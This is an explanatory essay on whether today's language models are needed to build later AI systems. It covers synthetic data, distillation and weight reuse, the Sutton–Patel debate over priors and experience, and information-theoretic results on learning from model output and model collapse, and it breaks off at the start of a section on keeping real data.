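# Whether today's language models are needed to build the AI systems that come after them

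## What language models can contribute to later AI systems

Developers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to build other AI systems. A language model can write text for a new model to learn from, grade the new model's answers, and do some of the programming and research. Developers can also copy its internal settings into a new system. Whether later systems need today's language models is an open question. The answer may differ between kinds of systems, and it depends largely on what "need" means.

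### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training means adjusting the weights to improve the predictions.

In *microgpt*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy reduced the whole procedure for training a language model to 200 lines of code. The toy model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,033 first names, according to the course notes *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026). Its tokens are single letters. Given "emm", the program assigns a probability to every letter that might follow. If the name on the list is "emma" and the program gave "a" a probability of one quarter, the penalty is 2 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of one quarter).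 At a probability of one half, it would be 1 bit. The program adds up the penalties for a name, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the total, and moves on to the next name. Karpathy considers everything a full-sized model adds to this "just efficiency".

Pretraining is the same exercise on a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text plausibly, but it needs further training to be useful for a particular purpose.

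Part of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a reward if the attempt went well, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded behaviour. For example, a language model might attempt a mathematics problem or a programming task. A verifier (anything that checks an answer independently of the model that wrote it, such as a test suite) passes or fails the attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever led to a pass more likely.

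Reinforcement learning is a slow way to take in information. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and yield only about one bit of feedback, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. With a pass-or-fail reward, a system that never succeeds learns nothing. What the system can already do when the trials begin, which researchers call its prior, therefore matters a great deal. On the other hand, reinforcement learning can work without anyone writing down the right answer beforehand, as long as there is a way to recognise one.

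A network's architecture specifies which units connect to which and what each layer computes. Its training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the accuracy of next-token predictions. A developer can change either one with little or no change to the other.

Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose attention layers let the model draw on every earlier token when it processes the current one. Long texts require a lot of computation, because the work grows with the square of the length. Some recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, therefore use full attention in only about one layer out of four. The other layers keep a running summary of fixed size, as *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) explains, and their work grows only in proportion to the length. Although the architecture is new, these models still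 predict the next token.

Diffusion language models instead change the training objective. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes a training loop that picks a random fraction for each text and blanks out roughly that share of its tokens. The network then predicts the missing tokens, and only the blanked positions count towards the loss. The model generates text by filling in many positions at once over several rounds, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The network can still be a transformer, but its attention has to cover later tokens as well as earlier ones.

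### Three kinds of successor

The usual successor to a language model has the same basic design and more weights, data or computing power. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news outlet Transformer. The first language models had no predecessor to learn from, so not every language model requires an earlier one. The claim worth testing is that today's models are needed to build successors that go beyond what those models can do.

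A successor may also be a language model with a different architecture or objective, such as the hybrid-attention and diffusion models above. Because it still learns from text, it should be able to use much of what an existing model can provide. How much it can use has to be tested by experiment.

Other AI systems learn from their own experience. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017, learned several board games by playing them, without studying human games. David Silver, who led that line of research, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at 5 billion dollars in April. Oak Lab, which Richard Sutton founded with a former student, has a similar aim. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to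 Start It Again* describes that aim as building agents that never stop learning from what happens to them.

World models are also learners of this sort. They predict how an environment changes in response to actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents one from Meta that learns from video. Parts of a clip are hidden, and the network predicts a compressed description of them, in a code it also learns, rather than their pixels. Unpredictable detail, such as the exact flicker of leaves, therefore need not take up its capacity. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the first stage of training used over one million hours of internet video, and the next used fewer than 62 hours of robot video to teach the model what actions do. The resulting model could plan movements for a real robot arm.

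These learners are not sharply distinct from language models. The part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of actions is a transformer, and it predicts the next video frame's description much as a language model predicts the next token. In September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announced a world model of the same name that learns from text as well as images, video and 3D data. This kind of successor differs from a language model mainly because it gets much of its knowledge from sensors, simulators or its own actions instead of from human writing.

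World Labs describes Atlas as "pretrained from scratch", which ordinarily means that training began from random weights rather than from a language model's weights. A language model could still have contributed in other ways, such as by writing captions for the training images or helping the engineers with their code.

### Four roles

Language models can write training text, known as synthetic data, for later models. In an experiment from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a language model rewrites ordinary web pages as Wikipedia-style articles, and a new model trains on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The originals average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a set of rewritten web text containing 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) trains a family of models on only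 synthetic text, but that text draws on seed articles, so the facts have a source outside the generator.

**Teacher.** In distillation, one model (the student) is trained to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, each specialised in one area such as mathematics, web search or safety, whose skills the developers wanted to combine in a single model. The student writes its own answer, and at each token the specialist for that subject supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those. This method is called on-policy distillation because the student does the writing. It gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying the specialists' texts, because they don't contain those mistakes.

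A new system can begin with the weights of an old one. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) takes a trained next-token model, makes its attention bidirectional, and continues training with a fill-in-the-blanks objective until it works as a diffusion model. The rest of the transformer's architecture stays the same. Conversion is attractive because it is cheaper than training from scratch. *BYOD* (2026), which has its own conversion recipe, estimates that the training run behind LLaDA, a diffusion language model that began from random weights, would cost about 675,000 dollars in rented hardware and electricity. A language model can also provide other starting materials for an agent that learns by trial and error, such as practice tasks or a reward that scores the agent's attempts.

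Language models can help with the research behind a later AI system without becoming part of it. AlexNot is a program that solves visual puzzles without a neural network, by searching for a short set of rules that explains the examples in each puzzle. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that models of the Claude family "assisted with code and research". None of Claude's weights went into the program. Language models could also play a much larger role in research. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up language model needn't be able to learn continually itself, since it might invent a method for doing so. Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon.

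One model can fill several of these roles at once. In *Don't Retrain, Align*, the original network provides the new model's starting weights, and a frozen copy of it then serves as the teacher. The roles also differ in how much they depend on the successor's design. Weights are useful only to a network with a largely matching layout, and rewritten web pages only to a system that learns from text. Research help doesn't depend on the successor's design, so it is the role most likely to matter for a radically different learner. It is also the hardest to trace afterwards.

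### Helpful, cheaper, required

People who say that later systems "need" language models may mean any of three things: that a language model makes the successor better, that it makes a successor of the same quality cheaper to build, or that nobody could build the successor without it. Evidence that a language model is helpful can easily be mistaken for evidence that it is required, as an episode from computer vision shows.

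*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that a program for finding objects in photographs could do as well without first training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, if it trained long enough on the task itself. Researchers had used ImageNet as a first step for years, and many thought a good detector needed it. The study trained the same detector with and without that step, on about 118,000 pictures with marked objects. After 180,000 steps, a typical training run, the detector that started with ImageNet scored 40.3 on a standard accuracy measure, and the one that started from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 with ImageNet and 41.3 without.

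On this task, then, ImageNet training saved time but did not improve the final accuracy. How much it saved depends on whether the ImageNet training itself is counted. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found, across a range of image-classification tasks, that networks with ImageNet training got close to their best accuracy about 17 times faster than networks without it. That figure counts only the training on the new task. When Kaiming He and colleagues also counted the ImageNet stage, the two routes needed roughly the same amount of training. Anyone who can download a ready-made network does save time, but someone had to train that network first. Similarly, a successor that borrows from a language model seems to need very little training if the original model's training is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable only where the original would exist anyway.

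Pretraining can still be necessary when data is scarce. When He and colleagues cut the detection set to 1,000 pictures, the detector pretrained on ImageNet scored 9.9 and the one without pretraining scored 3.5. Longer training didn't close the gap, and a search for better settings raised the lower score only to 5.4. With so little data, pretraining was necessary to reach 9.9, at least by any method they tried. With 10,000 pictures, the difference almost disappeared. Whether pretraining is required therefore depends on how much data and computing power the builders have and how good the result must be. The three researchers called ImageNet pretraining a "historical workaround" for times when data or computing power is short. It is fair to ask whether language models are the same sort of workaround on a much larger scale.

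### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence is argument. Sutton wants agents that learn from experience from the start, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a language model makes a good prior for such learning. Arguments like theirs can show what each side is committed to and what observation would distinguish their positions, but they don't provide measurements. Mathematical theory can go further and set a limit on what a student model could ever learn from a teacher model's output, though the limit applies to real systems only to the extent that the theorem's assumptions do.

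Controlled experiments compare two systems that differ only in whether a language model helped build them. They are the best test of whether the model's help is useful and, if costs are reported honestly, whether it makes the work cheaper. They are weaker evidence that the help is required. As the ImageNet case shows, the system built without it may have failed only because the experimenters stopped too soon or chose settings that suited its rival. Most of these experiments also use small models, because training large ones twice costs too much.

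Developers' practice provides evidence at full scale, but their use of a language model doesn't show that they need it, because they may choose a method for its speed or familiarity even when they have others. This evidence is also incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, especially those used only internally. Measurements of research done by AI can show that a language model speeds up work on a successor, but even if the speed-up is large, people might still have built the successor later without the model.

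Only a system built without a language model can refute outright the claim that language models are required, and one example is enough for the tasks it handles. A lack of examples is much weaker evidence for the claim, since it may only mean that few people have tried or that they ran out of money. To count in full, an example must have used language models in none of the four roles. AlexNot shows that a puzzle solver can run with no language model inside it, but no one can tell from its design whether its two makers would have finished it without Claude's help.

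## The argument over whether later systems need a language model first

Richard Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel both expect later AI systems to learn mostly from experience, but only Patel would start such a learner from a language model. Sutton invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Other researchers have taken each side, and their arguments differ in how many of the four roles they rule out.

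### Whether imitation gives a model prior knowledge

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel made the case for starting with a language model. He said that imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so some of its attempts succeed and it can then learn from those successes. Sutton disagreed, saying, "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth." He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess that can turn out to be right or wrong. A reinforcement learner has a standard for judging that guess, because the right action is the one that brings reward. In his view, pretraining only shows a model what people wrote and gives it no goal that would make one statement better than another.

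This is a fair description of pretraining, but the reinforcement learning that follows does have a ground truth, the verifier's results. In a follow-up for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that it hardly matters whether the pretrained model counts as knowledge of the world or only as a model of what people say, as long as it helps the system learn from ground truth later. His examples were models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. Sutton had already replied to the mathematical example in the interview, saying that mathematics is more like planning because the consequences of a step can be computed, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned. That reply allows a language model to have a goal in mathematics, which weakens the objection wherever answers can be checked reliably.

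Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that general methods which scale with computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to it. In the more recent Sequoia Capital interview, he said that prior knowledge can help and that nothing is wrong with it. So Sutton thinks a language model isn't required and tends to distract the researchers who use it.

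Sutton also accepts that agents could inherit what earlier ones learned. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but people could copy a digital agent and let the copy continue from there. He told Patel that this would be "a huge savings" and much more important than learning from people. Later agents would therefore start with the weights of earlier ones, as long as the first agent in the line had learned from experience, without inherited weights.

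Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, gave a technical reason why an existing language model can't be that first ancestor. Training a network on a single new example often damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed want to prevent this by giving every weight its own step size, which sets how much the weight changes at each update. Most weights would hardly change, so the network would retain what it had learned. It would learn these step sizes during training, and the algorithm would keep adding new units with random weights to maintain variety. Because the network has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else, Javed thinks developers would need to train a new model from scratch.

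If Javed is right, a language model's weights are useless to such a learner, but the learner could still read text that a language model wrote or learn to match its answers. Javed also wants agents to learn about human culture as part of their experience. He gave no experimental result for the claim about weights. One way to test it would be to take a trained language model and try to learn step sizes for it afterwards.

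### Why hard problems seem to call for a head start

Patel's best argument is that reinforcement learning could not have produced the Olympiad results from scratch, because an untrained system would never have found a correct answer to reward.

Suppose a problem has one correct answer, five tokens long, and the system chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000. A system that picks at random is right about 3 times in 10²⁴ tries (1 in 50,000⁵). A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 tries on average. Giving each of the five correct tokens a probability of 40% is enough to reach 1%, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01.

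Even if a trillion different five-token answers were correct, the random system would still need about 300 billion tries. Real attempts are also much longer, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the model has to write out each one in full, which takes far more computation than reading a finished text of the same length.

Imitation is most efficient where trial and error almost never succeeds. Showing the random system the correct five tokens gives it about 78 bits of information, because each token was one of 50,000 equally likely choices and so carries 15.6 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most 1 bit on average, and it gives that much only when the chance of passing is one half. At a 1% success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

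All of this assumes that a nearly correct answer gets no reward. If a grader marked each token as the system chose it, the search would split into five separate searches of at most 50,000 tries each, or 250,000 in total, with no language model involved. Arranging tasks by difficulty can have the same effect, since the system can practise on short answers before it attempts long ones. Self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, provides rewards from the first game because one player usually wins even when both play badly. As the players improve together, each one's chance of winning stays near one half, where each result is most informative. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without any human games.

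When Patel asked how an agent could learn from a reward that comes only once in ten years, such as the sale of a start-up, Sutton described a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimate, and that rise rewards the move long before the game ends. The agent also learns from everything it observes, by predicting what its actions will do and checking the prediction against what happens. This would supply most of its knowledge, and the reward only a small part.

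These methods have limits. A value function is guesswork until the agent has seen some outcomes. Somebody has to design the sequence of easier tasks, and a grader who can mark every token must already know the answer. An unproved theorem lacks the opponent and clear result that a game provides. The argument for a head start therefore holds where rewards are rare and nobody can supply intermediate ones. Even there, it shows only that the learner needs some prior. That could come from an earlier agent, as Sutton proposes, or from pretraining the new system on human text, which would not require any of today's models.

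### Fossil fuels and the order of events

Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels because neither is renewable. Patel adds that fossil fuels were still a necessary step, since nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion power plants. He suggests that human text may similarly be the plentiful, easily obtained resource that gets AI to the point where it can do without such text.

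An analogy can't show that there was no other route, and Patel's own example from Go suggests there can be one. AlphaGo started with human games. AlphaZero started without them and became the stronger player, though both played better than any person. Patel concludes only that human data does no harm at large scale but stops helping much. He thinks someone will probably find a method that starts with no knowledge and outperforms every AI system trained up to then, but he denies that this method has to come first.

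The comparison fits language models best in the role of researcher. A solar panel contains no coal, but coal powered the industry that led to it. A language model might likewise help invent a successor that contains none of its weights and learns from none of its text. Patel accepts this possibility and concedes a good deal to Sutton. He says that if language models reach human-level general intelligence first, the systems they go on to build "will almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

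Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem but shown little sign that it can ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because laboratories want methods that work and can do without a theory of why. He also reports the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that attention was useful. If the next design is also a new combination of known ideas, persistent search by language models may well find it. The mathematical results are weaker evidence that language models could find a design that needs a new concept.

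### Synthetic data in a big world

Sutton and Javed also reject using language models to generate training text. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked whether synthetic data could take AI beyond the limits of the internet, Sutton called the idea "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning. Any program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Sutton said an agent can't learn from such a program what another person is thinking or how the motors of a particular robot will wear.

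*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a formal problem. Earlier versions explicitly limited the agent's capacity. In this one, the agent is part of the environment, which constrains it however large it becomes. The result strengthens the case for learning that never stops, but it has little bearing on where learning should begin, because incomplete knowledge is still useful to an agent that keeps learning.

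Javed's objection was more practical. Anyone can write a program that produces endless useless data, so people have to decide which synthetic data is good. He gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what training data it needed, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Huang replied that the training results show which data helps, and that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had built those simulators and presumably corrected them whenever they didn't match real driving. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

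*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel paid for that compared public pretraining data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data generation, which machine-learning researchers achieved without being experts in any other field.

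This supports Javed in one respect, because people were still making the choices. But AI might take over choices of this kind, since a developer can test a dataset by training a model on it and measuring how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. That test can't measure how well the drone flies by echo, so Javed's objection is much stronger for physical skills than for abilities recorded in text.

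### Learners built on a different principle

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what language models learn to predict. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun wants a system to compress what it sees and hears into an abstract description and make its predictions in that form, as V-JEPA 2 does with video. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. Together, the two systems could test a plan internally before carrying it out.

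Experiments on whether next-token prediction leads to a sound model of the world have had mixed results. In a 2022 experiment described in Transformer, a small language model saw only lists of moves from the board game Othello, but its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal maps contained nonsensical routes and impossible physics. The second result favours LeCun because it shows that a transformer can make accurate predictions with a bad model of the city.

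Building a system without a language model removes the dependence on text, but the system then needs other data that is scarcer. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so much harder to find than text that start-ups pay people to film their housework with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Learning from experience can also be slow. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, while a person learns to drive in weeks.

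LeCun claims that scaling alone won't be enough, which leaves room for a language model to help build his systems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees a smaller role for language models. He expects human-level AI to start from random connections and use a learning method like the one in the brain's cortex. Language models might help people find that method, much as search engines and programming libraries do, but the method wouldn't be derived from them. The brain is good evidence that such a method exists, but weaker evidence that learning can start from nothing, since newborn babies already prefer patterns that resemble faces.

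In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a language model can't learn to keep learning by imitating people. A person who studies a subject for months changes the connections in their brain. A language model's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to imitate the effects of those changes using only the temporary activity inside the network.

Byrnes proposes training a language model on data from which everything related to linear algebra has been removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to consult and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. As the model produces each token, information passes through a limited number of layers in one direction, so there may be too few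 steps to build up from the basic concepts to the advanced ones. The model then has to start again at the next token, with a textbook it still doesn't understand.

One critic replied that the model can write notes, which let its first layer read at the next step what its last layer has worked out. The critic added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can easily absorb. Byrnes answered that the notes are only a longer textbook, which the model still has to understand in a single pass. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would require such deep conceptual learning, given how much a model has already learned in pretraining. No one has run an experiment to test these claims.

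Even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, a language model could still be the starting point for a learner whose weights change. He leaves open whether ordinary software that gathers new data and retrains the model in a loop could work, because the learning would then come from the software rather than from imitation. His argument about the brain, unlike the argument about imitation, gives a reason to expect later systems to be developed separately from language models.

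### How soon a new design could catch up

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how soon a replacement for language models would arrive if they can't reach human-level intelligence. If the replacement has to be as novel as the transformer, he estimates a 25% chance that it arrives within three years. If it has to be as large a breakthrough as deep learning, he estimates a 25% chance within five years.

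The figures come from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one common version, something of age T has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer was nine years old, so it had a 50% chance of going nine more years without an equally important successor, and a 75% chance of going three more. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the chance of an equally important successor reaches 25% after a little over five years. The rule is weak evidence because it uses only the age of an idea. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter because the number of researchers is growing and AI will help them.

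Alexander's more important point is that after the discovery, progress might resume roughly where language models had stopped. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. The computing power now exists, so a leading laboratory that believed in a new design could quickly give it enough to train a model the size of a human brain. The successor would benefit from language models even if it used none of them, because their success paid for the chips.

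This works only if the new design is held back by a lack of computing power. A world model might instead be held back by a lack of video. A robot that learns from real experience can't practise faster than real time, and Sutton rejects the man-made simulators that would remove this limit. An agent that learns entirely inside a computer, for example by proving theorems, could use the chips almost at once.

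Javed also doubts that the large laboratories would switch. He thinks that on the new path performance has to get worse before it gets better, and that companies committed to a product can't accept that. Alexander agrees that they won't risk a new design while scaling still works, but he expects them to try every available proposal within months if scaling stops working.

### Where the predictions differ

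The disagreement over adding continual learning to language models may be the quickest to settle. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the problem was easier than it looked, and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel had called it a "huge huge problem" that would take longer than a few years, though he thought letting a model decide when to retrain itself might come close. Javed predicts that no method of this kind will turn an existing model into the learner he wants. He grants that the programming tool Cursor already updates a model's weights from its users' activity, but Cursor pools data from many people for each update, and he wants a model that one person can teach.

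Byrnes and people who think a language model can learn new concepts through its own notes would predict different results on his linear algebra test. Patel suggests a similar but harder test of whether an AI system given only data from before 1700 can work out general relativity. If a model with fixed weights succeeded, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. A failure would not rule out that the same model could succeed if its weights were allowed to change.

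Alexander and Javed disagree about what will happen if language models stall. Alexander expects the large laboratories to adopt a new design and carry on at much the same pace after a few months of confusion. Javed expects the new kind of learner to look worse than language models at first, and to come from people who can tolerate that. Because poor early results wouldn't refute him, his prediction is hard to check until the new learners have had several years and a lot of computing power.

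Patel and Sutton differ most clearly on hard problems with rare rewards. Patel holds that present reinforcement learning methods can't get started on these problems without a prior from human data, although he thinks a method that needs no prior will probably come eventually. Sutton predicts that agents that learn from experience will eventually do better and scale further. Patel would be wrong about the need for a prior if a system that began with random weights and read no human text learned to prove difficult theorems by present methods. Success with a new method wouldn't refute him. Sutton's position would be much harder to defend if systems without a prior kept failing as their budgets grew, while otherwise identical systems that started from a language model succeeded.

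## What theory says about learning from a model's output

The mathematical counterpart to Sutton's complaint about synthetic data is the argument that a language model's output can't contain more than the model learned, so a successor trained on that output can at best match the model. A theorem called the data processing inequality appears to prove this.

### What the data processing inequality forbids

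Let W be some fact about the world, X the human text that a model learned from, and Y the text that the model writes. The mutual information I(W;X) measures, in bits, how much X reduces the uncertainty about W. If W affects Y only through X, then I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X). This holds for every method of turning X into Y, including those that use random numbers. For example, if X contains no information about how many people live in a certain village, then Y contains none either, however much the model writes.

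A student that reads only its teacher's text therefore can't gain more information about W than the teacher has. A student that also reads X can gain more, because the teacher may have missed much of what X contains. Similarly, a model that rewrites a web page draws on the page itself, so the measured gains from rewrites don't contradict the theorem.

The theorem also concerns information, which is not the same as skill, so a student can surpass its teacher without having any information the teacher lacked. One way is to avoid the teacher's random errors. Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly and scatters its errors over many different wrong answers. The teacher's most common answer to each question is then the correct one, so a student that learns to give that answer will always be right.

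### What a verifier adds

The inequality doesn't limit the student to what was in X if another source of information about W influences the training text. Suppose a model writes k answers to a question, and a judge picks one for the student to learn from. The judge contributes only this choice, which carries at most log₂(k) bits. Picking 1 answer out of 16 therefore adds at most 4 bits, and adds the full 4 only if each answer was equally likely to be picked. If the model judges its own answers using only what it learned from X, the choice adds no information about W, although the extra computation may still produce better training text.

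Picking the best of 16 answers to a question adds at most 4 bits of information, so doing this for a million questions adds at most 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A verifier that passes or fails each answer separately can add up to 16 bits per question, one per verdict.

However, a few bits of information can make a large difference. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A perfect verifier can find the correct answer among them, so the student learns from much better answers than the model usually gives. But selection can't supply an answer that the model never writes.

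Verifiers also differ in where their information comes from. A laboratory measurement adds new information about the world. A proof checker's verdict follows from the proof and the axioms, so by the standard of the inequality it adds nothing new. The verdict can still be very informative to real learners, because they lack the unlimited computing power that would let them work out every such verdict themselves.

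### Learners with limited computing power

AlphaZero is another example of this difficulty. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, and training used no human games. By the classical measures, the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program, yet it plays better than any person and its weights hold megabytes of learned chess. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

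Their alternative starts from the shortest way to describe a dataset in two parts. One part is a program that assigns probabilities to the data, and the other is the surprise that remains when the program makes its predictions. The program has to run within a time limit T. Among all such programs P, the best one minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X now stands for the dataset, |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average remaining surprise. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining surprise is its time-bounded entropy, which looks like pure chance to that learner. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, since the short program "guess half and half" can't be improved on. A repeating pattern has little of either.

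Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. The string contains no more information than the key for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it looks almost exactly like a string of coin tosses to an observer with realistic computing power. The information this second observer gains is new but useless, because there is nothing in it to learn.

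Finzi and colleagues then looked for useful information in cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. They ran three rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, so what a student model can learn from synthetic data depends heavily on which computation produced it.

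A student model may even have to learn to do something that the source of its data never did. Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a murder mystery. A model that can predict the culprit's name must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the novelist could choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards. In a small version of this, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence, using a procedure that the program did not contain.

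Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from data, but not whether a particular task requires that structure. In a chess experiment, models given the final board before the moves had a harder prediction problem and learned more structure than models given the moves first. After further training, they were much better at judging which side was ahead but no better at chess puzzles. The theory removes the general objection to training later AI systems on synthetic data, but it doesn't show that a language model has to write that data, since a few lines of code for the cellular automaton Rule 54 can also generate data with structure to learn.

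### How repeated copying loses information

A different worry is what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. Suppose heights in a town follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. We measure 100 people and fit a curve to the measurements. We then discard the measurements, draw 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

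The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. With n samples per generation, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. For n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

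The loss of variance affects the extremes most. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, if the mean is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 195 cm falls from about 1 in 160 to roughly 1 in 50,000, so a sample of 100 will almost never include one. The mean also shifts randomly, at first by about 1 cm per generation, and nothing in the procedure returns it to 170 cm.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and repeated multiplication shrinks the variance in a typical run, just as a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance in nearly all the others approaches zero.

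In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved the best-known result on model collapse. With the corrected formula and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because extremes are lost, although readers usually treat the two as one phenomenon.

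Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some sentences that the first model would never have produced. Performance on real articles got worse, though the decline was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

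Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the number of generations a Gaussian takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, 100 generations of maximum-likelihood fits would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. They also studied a model that records only how often each word occurs. A word that appears λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. After 100 generations, the guaranteed chance of survival is 63% for a word that appeared 100 times and only 1% for a word that appeared once. Rare knowledge can therefore disappear early, even though common knowledge is fairly safe for a long time.

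### Keeping the real data

All these proofs assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to them.

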